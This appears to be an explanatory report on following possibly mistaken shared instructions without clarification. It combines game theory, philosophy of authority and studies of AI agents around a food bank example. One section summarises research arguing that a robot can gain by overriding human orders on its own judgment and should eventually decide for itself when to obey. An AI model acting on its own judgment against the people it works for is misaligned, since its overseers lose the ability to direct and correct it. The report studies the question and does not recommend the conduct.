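# Following a shared instruction that may be wrong when nobody can ask about it

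## What is a coordination signal, and how can it be mistaken?

A coordination signal is an instruction or recommendation that a person, organization or system sends to several agents so that their actions fit together. Examples include a traffic light, a captain's order to abandon ship, and a text message telling a group of friends where to meet. Such signals work because each recipient can assume that the others will act on them too. A recipient who notices a mistake and quietly corrects for it may therefore end up out of step with everyone else, even if the correction is sensible. If nobody can reach the sender, the recipient has to choose between following a signal that may be wrong and making a correction that perhaps nobody else is making. Game theorists, philosophers of authority and accident investigators have each studied parts of this problem, and researchers who test AI agents have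 recently encountered it too.

Suppose the organiser of a food bank tells two volunteers, Ana and Ben, in a group chat to set up at the church hall tonight. The only other possible venue is the school. Ana drives the van with the food, and Ben has the tables and the keys to both buildings, so neither can open a stall alone. The organiser is the *issuer* of the signal, and Ana and Ben are its *members*, the agents the issuer addresses. On her way, Ana passes the hall and sees dark windows and a builder's lorry at the door. This is *private evidence*, which is information one member has, and the others may lack, about whether the signal is right. Ben may or may not have driven down the same road an hour earlier.

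The message itself is close to *common knowledge*, because both volunteers can see that both have received it. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates why this takes more than everyone knowing, using students who each know that their instructor will be late but may each suppose that no one else knows. When one of them mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know. If the organiser had texted Ana and Ben separately, each would have known where to go but would have had to guess whether the other knew.

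### Orders, recommendations and conventions

The organiser's signal, "set up at the church hall", could be a command or counsel. Hobbes pointed out in *Leviathan* that both use the words "do this", and that readers constantly confuse them. He distinguished them by the reason given for acting. A command comes "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it", whereas counsel rests on the benefit to the person who hears it.

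Philosophers today draw a related distinction between practical and theoretical authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates with a doctor. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directive gives its subjects a reason to do something. Most theorists hold that this second reason comes from who issued the directive, whatever its content. So if the organiser was only recommending the hall as the better venue, Ana's lorry, as evidence that the hall is shut, directly weakens her reason to go. If the organiser was giving an order that she has a duty to obey, some of that reason may survive the evidence, though how much is disputed.

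A convention has no issuer. In the standard analysis, by the philosopher David Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. People drive on the right because other people do, and driving on the left would have served as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet at either restaurant and 0 if they miss each other. Neither restaurant is the wrong one, so a habit of going to Luigi's cannot be mistaken about the world in the way that the organiser's text can.

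A signal can help even when one diner prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. Suppose meeting is worth 2 to the one who gets the favourite and 1 to the other, and missing each other is worth 0 to both. In one equilibrium, each picks at random, choosing the preferred restaurant two times in three, but they miss each other so often that each can expect only 2/3. If both instead watch a single coin toss and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails, each can expect 3/2. The game theorist Robert Aumann called this kind of arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each member does best by following the recommendations if the others follow theirs. The coin carries no information about the restaurants and is useful only because both diners see it.

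Ana can tell from the organiser's text where Ben will be, as she could from the coin. The text also includes a claim about which building is better, and that claim can be false even when the text coordinates them perfectly.

### Where the mistake can enter

In the simplest case, the issuer is wrong about the world. For example, the organiser thought the hall was free when it was not. Ana can detect this mistake on her own if she has the right evidence, because looking at the building can show her whether the hall is free.

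An issuer can also be right about the world but choose the wrong words. Perhaps the organiser meant the chapel hall across town. Ana will notice a problem if she can't follow the instruction as written, for instance because the town has two church halls. But if the organiser mistakenly named a plausible place, she can't detect the mistake from the message. Among AI agents, even a missing detail can go unnoticed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of one agent telling another to "set the counter". The second agent may pick a different counter or value from the one intended, and a language model may invent the missing detail where a person would have noticed it was missing.

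A signal can also be right when it is sent and become wrong later. For example, the hall was fine when the organiser wrote at noon, but a pipe burst at three. From the road, this looks the same as if the organiser had never checked. Ana can tell the two cases apart only if she knows both when the organiser wrote and when the builders came.

The message may also have arrived in a form the issuer never sent. A prankster may have borrowed the organiser's phone, or a fault may have dropped the word "not" from "not the church hall". An unfamiliar number or a missing sign-off might reveal a forgery, but if the forgery is competent, Ana can judge it only by the state of the hall. A fault might garble only one of the two copies, so that Ben is reading a different instruction, and Ana could find this out only by looking at his phone.

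In each of these cases, Ana could in principle discover the mistake from a fact about the building, the message or the clock. In the remaining kind of mistake, Ana and Ben receive the same words but understand them differently. This is harder for Ana to detect because the evidence is in Ben's head.

### The same words, read differently

In Lewis's account of common knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a public announcement gives a group common knowledge of what follows from it only if the members know that they share background information and standards of reasoning. Each member must be able to count on the others to draw the same conclusions she does. Otherwise, everyone can hear the announcement and still have no common belief about what to do.

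Crescenzi (2022), in *Coordination through ambiguous language*, describes a central banker who announces that interest rates will stay the same if growth is "sustained" and will fall otherwise. Every firm hears the speech, but each has its own idea of the growth rate at which "sustained" begins, and none knows where the others draw the line. The public speech therefore works like a set of private messages. In Crescenzi's model, players may disagree about whether the same sentence is true in the same state of the world. When all players interpret the language alike, any plan of coordination that they have no reason to depart from is an ordinary correlated equilibrium. When they interpret it differently, the result is a "subjective" correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by her own beliefs about what will happen, but the players' beliefs need not match. The mismatch can last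 because no player sees a reason to change course.

Vague words do not always prevent coordination, though. In an example from Sbardolini's *Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty* (2021), Shiv and Logan have just moved to a new town and want to try a restaurant if it is close and eat at home if it is far. Over some middle range of distances, Shiv would call it close and Logan would call it far. If Shiv announces that it is far, Logan will agree, because Logan thinks it is far whenever Shiv does. If Shiv announces that it is close, Logan may think Shiv has misjudged, and Shiv knows this. If γ is the chance that the restaurant is in the middle range, and δ is the chance that it is close given that it is not in that range, then both think it is close with probability δ(1 − γ). Sbardolini has them go out when this probability exceeds one half, but acknowledges that the cut-off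 is somewhat arbitrary. With δ at 0.8, going out together still works as long as γ is below 37.5%.

That calculation assumes that Shiv and Logan know how likely they are to differ, which people appear to be bad at judging. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Half the participants judged animals and half judged American politicians, and they answered every question twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. From the answers, the researchers estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. Participants also overestimated how many people in a hundred would agree with them. The differences in meaning may not affect what people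 do, since two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale and still both fetch the penguin when someone asks for it. The overconfidence matters more here because a member who misreads a signal, or whose partner does, will usually feel no doubt.

Language models can show the same false confidence. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models that had to coordinate but could not agree on a code beforehand. In one game, the first player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to the second player, Bob, by switching a light on or off at no penalty, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game for a reward of 1 point. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong, but he can decline to guess for 0.5. No convention connects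 the light to either animal, so the sound choice is to remove the wall and finish with a certain 5 points.

Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that nothing favoured one code over the other, then chose "light on" for cat as the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "light on" to mean dog and called that the natural convention. Across pairs of different models, average scores fell well below 5. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and otherwise left the light on whichever animal it saw. Among newer models, more reasoning effort led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. Because one player signals to the other and no outside issuer addresses both, the game tests whether two agents read a signal the same way,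 not whether they would obey a doubtful one.

Two agents can also coordinate well while interpreting signals differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis and Yaman (2025) had simulated agents develop a vocabulary when they shared only the signal and the outcome. The populations always learned to coordinate as well as the game allowed. In some of them, however, the agents used and interpreted the signals differently, which became apparent only when they met new partners and failed to coordinate.

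### Who can still talk to whom

*Clarification* is an answer from the issuer about what the signal meant or whether it still holds. A group may be unable to get it even when the issuer is in the room. Hobbes observed that a single listener can interrupt a speaker and examine his reasons, but a multitude is too large to do this. The most important cases for this report are those where the issuer can't be reached, and "nobody can ask" can describe quite different situations among them.

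People may be unable to communicate at all. Ana's phone is dead, so she can't reach the organiser or Ben. She has to decide what to do about the lorry without knowing what Ben has seen or what he will do.

In another case, the members can talk to each other but not to the organiser, who is on a plane. Ana can ring Ben to compare their copies of the message, check whether they mean the same building by "the church hall", and share what each has seen. They can also agree to go to the school, so that they don't end up in different places. But they cannot learn whether the organiser already knew about the builders and had arranged to use the hall anyway.

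The issuer may also answer too late. The organiser picks up the phone at nine, after the queue has gone home. For tonight's decision, this is no more useful than no answer, and it may be worse, because Ana may be tempted to wait for the answer, and while she waits she is at neither building.

### The example in numbers

The food bank example can serve as a model for the rest of the argument once we add figures. An issuer tells two team members which of two places to go to. They cannot communicate with the issuer or each other, and they interpret the signal the same way. Both want the best result for the team. A *split* occurs when some members follow the signal and others do not, which with two members leaves one at each place. *Joint error* occurs when all members follow a wrong signal.

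| Outcome | Mild version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the right place | 10 | 10 |
| Split | 0 | 0 |
| Both at the wrong place | 4 | −20 |

In the mild version, the wrong building is merely out of the way, and the stall feeds fewer people. In the harmful version, its ceiling is unsafe, and opening the stall brings a crowd under it. A volunteer cannot open the stall alone, so if the two split up, they do no good and no harm. If both abandon a correct signal, they end up together at the wrong building, and the bottom row of the table applies to them too.

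The signal is right with probability 0.9. The remaining 0.1 covers an ill-informed issuer, a slip in the wording, a late change or a forgery, provided that both members received the same text. Each member may also receive a private warning, like Ana's lorry. A warning comes with probability 0.8 if the signal is wrong and 0.1 if it is right (sometimes a builder's lorry is just parked there). The warnings are independent given whether the signal is right, so one member's warning doesn't then change the probability that the other receives one.

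How much should a warned member still trust the signal? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

P(right | warning) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.17 = 9/17, or about 53%.

Over a thousand such evenings, the signal would be right on 900, and Ana would get a false warning on 90 of them. The signal would be wrong on the other 100, and she would get a warning on 80 of them. She would therefore get 170 warnings in total, and the signal would be right on 90 of those evenings.

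The result surprises many people because the warning is eight times as likely to appear when the signal is wrong as when it is right. But the odds that the signal was right started at nine to one, and dividing by eight leaves nine to eight. If Ana had started with only 50% confidence in the organiser, the same warning would have lowered it to 11%. A member who receives no warning can raise her confidence from 90% to nearly 98%.

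So a warned member should think the signal slightly more likely to be right than wrong, with a 53% chance of being right. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the *following threshold*, the lowest probability that the signal is right at which following it is the better choice. Ana's threshold depends partly on what Ben does.

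## How does an instruction to a group differ from one to a single agent?

Suppose Ana has the food, the tables and both sets of keys, so she can open a stall at either building without Ben. The right building is worth 10 to her, and in the mild version the wrong one is worth 4. If p is the probability that the organiser named the right building, going to the hall is worth 10p + 4(1 − p) and going to the school is worth 10(1 − p) + 4p, so the hall is the better choice when p is above one half. The threshold is the same in the harmful version, because a mistake is equally bad at either building.

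After seeing the lorry, Ana puts p at 53%, so she still goes to the hall. If she then saw a second, independent warning of the same strength, p would fall to about 12% and she would drive to the school. An agent acting alone can weigh the signal like any other evidence about where to go.

### One human and one robot

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analysed an agent in this position. In their model, a human and a robot share the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. She gives the robot orders, which are usually good but sometimes poor. The robot can treat each order as evidence about her preferences, and after enough orders it may know them well enough to recognise a mistake.

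The researchers defined obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward it can expect compared with always following orders. They proved that a robot acting on its average estimate of the human's preferences, given all her past orders, never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one. Blind obedience is optimal only if the human makes no mistakes. As orders accumulate, the robot comes to follow only those that really are best. Its autonomy advantage is ultimately larger when the human is erratic, but it learns her preferences more slowly.

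These results assume that the robot has the right model of what the human could want. In simulations where the model left out features that mattered to her, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues also proposed a test in which the robot obeys for a trial period and tracks how often it would have refused a first order. If it would have refused often, its model is probably wrong and it should keep obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse orders, cites this work.

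Only one robot receives the order in this model, so the reward depends on what that robot does, and nobody is relying on it to do what the order said. If two such robots at the food bank had seen different evidence, one might sensibly conclude that the hall was right and the other that the school was. Each would be improving on the order by its own estimate, but no stall would open.

### When the partner will follow

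Now give Ben back the tables and the keys, and suppose he will go to the hall whatever he has seen. (Ana may well be unsure of this, which makes her problem harder.) Let R be the value of joint success, W the value of joint error and S the value of a split. If Ana follows the signal, she can expect pR + (1 − p)W. If she goes to the school, she gets S whether the organiser was right or not, because Ben is at the hall. Following is at least as good when pR + (1 − p)W ≥ S, which rearranges to

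p ≥ (S − W) / (R − W).

The right-hand side is her following threshold.

In the mild version, the threshold is (0 − 4) / (10 − 4), or −2/3. No probability is that low, so Ana should go to the hall even if she is certain that it is the wrong building. A stall in the wrong place still feeds some people, whereas a van outside a locked school feeds nobody. If she were working alone with the same certainty, she would go to the school and get the full 10.

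In the harmful version, the threshold is (0 + 20) / (10 + 20), or 2/3, and Ana's 53% is below it. Following the signal would be worth about −4.1 to the team and going elsewhere is worth 0, so she should stay away. Ben will be alone in the hall with his tables, but no crowd will gather under the unsafe ceiling.

Having a partner therefore makes Ana more willing to follow the instruction in the mild version and less willing in the harmful one. Her threshold for following is below one half whenever a split is worse than the average of joint success and joint error. A split is worth 0 in both versions, and the average is 7 in the mild version and −5 in the harmful one.

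Ana is more cautious in the harmful version because she can prevent a stall from opening, not because she is working in a group. When she worked alone, we required her to open a stall somewhere. Suppose she can also stay at home for a value of 0 when working alone. Going to the hall is then worth 30p − 20, which beats staying at home only if p is above 2/3, the same threshold as before. She should go to the school if p is below 1/3 and stay at home if p is between 1/3 and 2/3.

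The table shows the best choice and its expected value in each case. The lone agent can stay at home, and the member's partner always goes to the hall.

| Chance the signal is right | Alone, mild | Member, mild | Alone, harmful | Member, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Hall, 9.4 | Hall, 9.4 | Hall, 7 | Hall, 7 |
| 53% | Hall, 7.2 | Hall, 7.2 | Home, 0 | School, 0 |
| 10% | School, 9.4 | Hall, 4.6 | School, 7 | School, 0 |

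The bottom row shows the difference. An agent working alone who has strong evidence against the signal can get a good outcome by going to the other building. A group member with the same evidence, such as Ana, can join in the error or prevent it, but can't get both people to the right place, even if she knows where it is.

### When obeying is each member's best choice

The threshold is a special case of the condition that defines Aumann's correlated equilibrium, which he introduced in 1974 and developed further in 1987. Imagine that a mediator draws a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only her own part. Write π(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for the probability that the mediator recommends action xᵢ to player i and the combination x₋ᵢ to the others, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if, for every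 player i, every action xᵢ that the mediator might recommend to her and every alternative yᵢ,

Σ π(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the mediator might have told the others. In words, a player who hears her recommendation considers what the others have probably heard, assumes that they will obey, and finds that no other action would give her more on average.

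The game of Chicken shows why keeping the recommendations private can matter. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (Giordano, 2026) presents it as two firms that can each expand or stay small in a market with room for only one expansion. Suppose each earns 5 if both stay small and 0 if both expand. If only one expands, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. Without a mediator, one equilibrium is for each firm to decide by tossing its own coin, which earns each 3.5 on average.

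Suppose an analyst chooses with equal probability among three plans: both firms stay small, only the first expands, or only the second does. A firm told to expand knows that its rival has been told to stay small, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 5 by refusing. A firm told to stay small knows only that its rival is equally likely to have been told to stay small or to expand. Staying small is worth (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, and expanding is worth (7 + 0)/2, also 3.5. A firm gains nothing by disobeying either instruction, so the condition holds. Each firm's expected payoff is 14/3, or about 4.67.

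The arrangement would fail if a firm told to stay small could see that its rival had been told the same, because the first firm would then expand and get 7. Ana and Ben have no such conflict of interest, and their signal works better because it is public.

In Chicken, the players know the payoffs of every combination of actions. Ana doesn't, because she is unsure which building is right. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris extended Aumann's idea to such cases under the name *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. The mediator's recommendation may now depend on the state of the world, and each player may also have private evidence about that state. If θ is the state and tᵢ is player i's private evidence, the condition becomes

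Σ P(θ, x₋ᵢ | xᵢ, tᵢ) [uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum now runs over the possible states as well as the others' recommendations. Obeying has to be best for every piece of evidence a player might receive, including evidence that the mediator has made a mistake.

The organiser's text meets this condition only in the mild version. If Ana has seen nothing unusual, she puts the chance that the hall is right at nearly 98%, and obeying is best in both versions. If she has seen the lorry, obeying is worth 7.2 in the mild version and −4.1 in the harmful one, as before. For both volunteers to have reason to obey in the harmful version, whatever they saw on the way, the organiser would have to be more reliable. Since a warning divides the odds by eight and Ana needs odds of two to one, the organiser's odds of being right would have to start at sixteen to one, a reliability of about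 94%.

### When members know only part of the odds

Both conditions assume that the players know how the mediator chooses recommendations, but people who receive advice often know much less. Giordano asks what a mediator can achieve by revealing only some facts about the process. In this model, the players fill in the rest by a fixed rule. In the main case, they adopt the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most evenly spread one consistent with what they have heard.

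In the example of the two firms, suppose the analyst now always tells both to stay small, but discloses only that it never tells both to expand. That leaves three possible pairs of recommendations, which the firms treat as equally likely. They therefore believe they are in the correlated equilibrium described above, and they obey. Each earns 5 every time, which is more than the 14/3 available when they know the true odds. No correlated equilibrium could produce this outcome every time, because a firm that knew its rival would always stay small would expand.

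The same ignorance can make obedient members fail to coordinate. In another of Giordano's examples, two divisions of an organisation must choose a technical standard, and each gets a recommendation from a consultant. The divisions know how often each recommendation is made, but not how the two are related. Under the maximum-entropy rule they assume that the recommendations are independent, and on that assumption obeying is optimal. In fact, the consultants always recommend different standards, so the divisions obey and choose different standards every time.

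Giordano proves that a mediator can bring about any combination of actions that has some chance of occurring in some correlated equilibrium. It can do so every time if the payoffs are rational numbers, and as close to every time as it likes if they are not. It cannot bring about any other combination, however little it discloses.

A lone decision-maker can be misled in a similar way. In Giordano's example, a judge thinks a defendant has a one-in-three chance of being guilty and will convict if this rises to one half. The prosecutor can send her one of two messages. He always sends the first, but tells her only that he never sends the second when the defendant is guilty. She assumes that he sends the two equally often when the defendant is innocent, so she puts the chance of guilt at one half and convicts everyone. If she knew how he chose messages, he could get a conviction in at most two-thirds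 of cases.

These mathematical results assume that players follow the rule, and it would take experiments to show whether people obey recommendations in practice. Giordano also leaves open what happens when players learn from past outcomes. For example, the divisions would presumably become suspicious after choosing incompatible standards ten times in a row.

### Actions on a scale

Ana has so far chosen between two buildings, but many signals guide the choice of a number, such as a price or a time, and a member can follow these part of the way. Morris and Shin, who were interested in how financial markets respond to central bank announcements, introduced the standard model in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002).

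Suppose that many volunteers must decide when to arrive to unload a delivery. The organiser has announced that it will come at six. Ana, one of the volunteers, would have guessed seven, judging by the traffic. Each volunteer has a private estimate like hers, with an independent error. The *precision* of a piece of information is one divided by the variance of its error. Let a be the precision of the public announcement and b the precision of each private estimate.

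Each volunteer wants to arrive close to the true delivery time and close to when the others arrive. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much the second aim matters. In the model, a volunteer's best arrival time is (1 − r) times her estimate of the delivery time plus r times her estimate of the average arrival time.

If only the delivery mattered, Ana would give the announcement a weight of a/(a + b) and her own estimate the rest. With equal precision, that means arriving at half past six. But suppose the other volunteers give the announcement a weight of k. Their private errors cancel out in a large group, so on average they arrive at k times the announced time plus (1 − k) times the true time. Working this into Ana's best arrival time gives the announcement a weight of

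a/(a + b) + rk × b/(a + b).

In equilibrium, everyone uses the same weight, so this expression must equal k. Solving for k gives

k = a / (a + b(1 − r)).

With a = b and r = 0.8, the weight is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for an agent acting alone. Ana arrives at ten past six.

Suppose everyone starts with a weight of 0.5. Ana's best response is 0.7, because the others are leaning towards six o'clock and she wants to be near them. If everyone moves to 0.7, the best response rises to 0.78, then 0.81, and so on towards 0.83, even though nobody has become more confident in the organiser.

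Morris and Shin explain the effect through beliefs about beliefs. Ana's best estimate of the delivery time is half past six. She expects the others' estimates to average quarter past, because she knows they heard the announcement but not whether they share her view of the traffic. She expects them to think the average is about seven minutes past. Each further step takes her closer to the announced time, which everyone has heard.

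### How the extra weight can harm a group

If the organiser's announcement is off by an hour, the members of a group that relies heavily on it will all be badly wrong. Agents acting alone would err in the same way, but by less, because they would give more weight to their own estimates.

Whether this is bad for the group depends on what the group gains when its members act alike. In Morris and Shin's model, it gains nothing, because when one member earns more for being close to the others, another earns less. The group as a whole does better only when its members' actions are closer to the truth. Morris and Shin based the payoff for being close to the others on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of financial markets to a beauty contest in which entrants try to guess which faces the other entrants will pick.

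We can measure the group's loss by the average squared distance from the truth, and set the variance of a private estimate at 1. With no announcement, the loss is 1. An equally precise announcement would cut it to 0.5 if everyone weighted the announcement and their private estimate by precision, but in equilibrium with r = 0.8 it cuts the loss only to 0.72.

If the announcement is instead only a tenth as precise as a private estimate, it deserves a weight of 1/11, but in equilibrium the volunteers give it 1/3. The loss rises to 1.56, so the group would have been better off if the organiser had said nothing. This happens even though each volunteer responds sensibly to the weight that the others give the announcement.

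Many readers took the paper as a warning against central bank transparency. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the model but argued that its harmful cases are unlikely. Making the announcement slightly more precise harms the group only if a/b is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). The maximum of this expression is 1/8, at r = 3/4, so harm is possible only if the public signal is more than eight times as noisy as each person's private information. Svensson thought this implausible for a central bank, which spends far more studying the economy than any private agent does.

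He also found that having the announcement is worse than having none only if a/b is below 2r − 1, which is 0.6 at r = 0.8 and always less than 1. An announcement at least as precise as a private estimate therefore always helps.

In their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions but pointed out that when coordination matters a great deal, an announcement can need high precision to be better than silence. At r = 0.95, it must be at least 90% as precise as a private estimate. They also questioned the assumption that public and private errors are independent. If the organiser and the volunteers all heard the same bad traffic report, the announcement repeats an error the volunteers have already made.

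In their example, a central bank has two sources of information, one of which shares an error with the private estimates. The bank can announce its best estimate from both sources or a less precise one from the independent source alone. If the shared error is twice as large in the bank's source as in the private estimates, their formula gives a loss of about 0.39 for the more precise announcement and 0.35 for the less precise one. Svensson considered it more sensible to assume that the shared error is equally large in both, as it would be if the bank simply averaged private estimates. The more precise announcement is then clearly better, with a loss of 0.2. How far a group should trust its issuer therefore depends on where the issuer got its information as well as how accurate that information is.

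The two-player version of the model in Morris and Shin (2002), *Web Appendix for “Social Value of Public Information”*, is closer to the food bank. The state is either 0 or 1, and each signal is either right or wrong. Each player picks a number, again balancing closeness to the truth against closeness to the other player's number. As r approaches 1, both players act only on the public signal. Yet making that signal more reliable can harm them only if each private signal is right at least 97.1% of the time. Ana's evidence is much weaker, since she gets no warning on a fifth of the evenings when the organiser is wrong.

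### When a group should lean on the signal

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, examined what a group gains when its members act alike, whereas the debate over central banks was about how precise the signal is. They compared equilibrium with the best rule members could agree on in advance for how each would use the information she later received, given that they could not communicate afterwards. This is a demanding but fair standard for a group that cannot ask questions, because it does not require anyone to know what only another member has seen.

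Their test compares two numbers. The *equilibrium degree of coordination* measures how strongly each member wants to match the average action. The *socially optimal degree of coordination* measures how strongly she would have to want this for the group to get the best result. Members give the public signal too much weight if the first number is larger than the second, and too little if it is smaller.

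If the members of a group rely on a shared instruction that is wrong, they all err in the same direction, whereas if they rely on their private information, their errors scatter around the truth. The more this scatter harms the group, the more its members should rely on the shared instruction.

In the beauty contest, the equilibrium degree of coordination is r and the optimal degree is 0, so the extra weight on the public signal is pure waste. But Angeletos and Pavan describe another economy, in which each firm's return on investment rises with average investment across firms and the optimal degree is twice the equilibrium one. If the equilibrium degree is 0.3 and public and private information are equally precise, firms give the public signal a weight of 0.59, but the group would do best with 0.71. An observer who saw only that firms reacted strongly to a public announcement could not tell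 which economy they were in.

When all members share the same goal, as Ana and Ben do, the two numbers can be the same. Suppose the volunteers really need each other to unload the delivery. Let the group's loss be (1 − r) times the average squared distance from the delivery time, plus r times the average squared distance from the group's average arrival time. The weight that minimises this loss is a/(a + b(1 − r)), the same as the equilibrium weight above. With equal precision and r = 0.8, the loss is 0.17 at a weight of 0.83 and 0.30 at the lone agent's weight of 0.5. Ana is then right to arrive at ten past six, even though her own best estimate of the delivery time is half past.

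But a shared goal does not always favour the signal. Morris and Shin describe a problem Roy Radner studied in 1962, in which two team members lose more when their errors point in the same direction. The team's best rule then gives less weight to public information than a lone agent would. For example, if public and private information are equally precise and each member's extra loss is half the product of the two errors, the best weight on public information is 0.4. This resembles the harmful version of the food bank, where being wrong together is the worst outcome and Ana has reason to hold back.

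The weight can fall much further if only the group's total matters. Suppose ten volunteers are each cooking for an unknown number of guests, and it doesn't matter who cooks how much. The errors in their own estimates will partly cancel out, but an error in the organiser's announcement will affect all ten pots. If the announcement is as precise as each volunteer's own estimate, each should give it a weight of only 1/11.

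## What changes when nobody can ask the issuer?

One call to the organiser would settle Ana's doubt about the hall. How much she loses by not being able to call depends on who else would have heard the answer. Suppose she has seen the lorry, thinks there is a 53% chance that the hall is right, and expects Ben to go there whatever he has seen. Suppose also that the organiser knows which building is right and would answer truthfully.

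| Who hears the answer | Mild version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.18 | 0 |
| Only Ana | 7.18 | 5.29 |
| Ana and Ben | 10 | 10 |

In the mild version, Ana's best choice without an answer is to follow the text, which is worth 7.18. If she and Ben both heard the answer, they would meet at the right building, which is worth 10, so the answer adds 2.82. In the harmful version, her best choice without an answer is to break the coordination, which is worth 0, so the same answer adds 10.

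In the mild version, an answer that reaches only Ana has no value. She would learn whether the hall is right, but Ben is going there anyway, and a stall in the wrong building is still better than a split. In the harmful version, a private answer has some value because she can join Ben if the hall is safe and stay away if it isn't, but it can't get both of them to the school. Clarification therefore has its full value only if it is shared, and it has no value unless shared when following even a wrong instruction is better than splitting up.

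It also matters whether the members know that they have the same information. Suppose the organiser sends Ana and Ben separate private messages saying that the school is the right place. Ana thinks Ben still believes it is the hall, so she goes to the hall to avoid a split. Ben reasons the same way about Ana, and they meet at the hall even though both know it is wrong. A message to the group chat would have avoided this by making the change common knowledge.

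### When asking is possible but slow

An answer is worth much less to a member who has no particular doubt. Without the lorry, a shared answer would be worth only 0.14 to Ana in the mild version and 0.72 in the harmful one. Asking also takes the issuer's time, and the member may have to wait for a reply.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that share one human. Each agent has its own task and lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can either search old records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also submit a question. The human is available with probability *a* in each period and answers at most one question at a time. An agent can keep searching after asking, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer.

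Consider an agent that has asked its question and has no other work left. If the human is unavailable, the agent should search again as long as

q(η + w/a) > c,

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the human's time in answering, w is the cost of each period of delay and c is the cost of a search. The term w/a appears because the expected wait is 1/a periods. In one of their examples, the information is in the records with probability 0.6, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. With w and η at 1, c at 0.1 and the human available half the time, the agent should give up after five failed searches. By the same formula, it should give up after six if the human is available a quarter of the time, and after seven if the human is available a tenth of the time. As *a* approaches zero, the expected wait grows without limit and another search is always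 better than just waiting.

Other work can make it better to ask sooner, because the agent can do that work while it waits for the reply. In another example, adding one unit of work means the probability that the agent uses a human answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Wang and colleagues compared several rules for asking in 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Always asking and never searching had an average cost 6.3% above the optimum when the human was always available, and 60.1% above it when the human was available a quarter of the time. They also had a language model carry out purchasing tasks in which the buyer had not stated the longest acceptable delivery time. Here they compared always asking with their own policy, which accounts for how each question delays the other agents. When the search cost was low, reducing the human's availability from always to a quarter of the time raised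 the average cost from 12.6 to 31.5 under their policy, and from 13.4 to 42.1 under always asking. When the search cost was high, both policies averaged 13.4 with the human always available, but the same reduction raised the average to 40.3 under their policy and 46.6 under always asking. Each average for the purchasing tasks covers only ten sets of four tasks, and at low availability the costs varied widely with when the human was free.

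These agents differ from Ana and Ben in two ways. Their tasks are separate, so an answer given to one agent never has to reach another. They also never act on a guess, so an agent without an answer leaves its task unfinished, whereas Ana has to choose where to be at six o'clock even if she has none.

An answer can also come after the member has done most of the work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues removed information from 84 versions of office, coding and tool-use tasks, and supplied it when an AI agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. They measured progress against the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. The agents could not ask for the missing information, so the experiment isolates the effect of timing. It covered four models and more than 6,000 runs.

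The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that require an agent to use software tools. The figures below show the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| An input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

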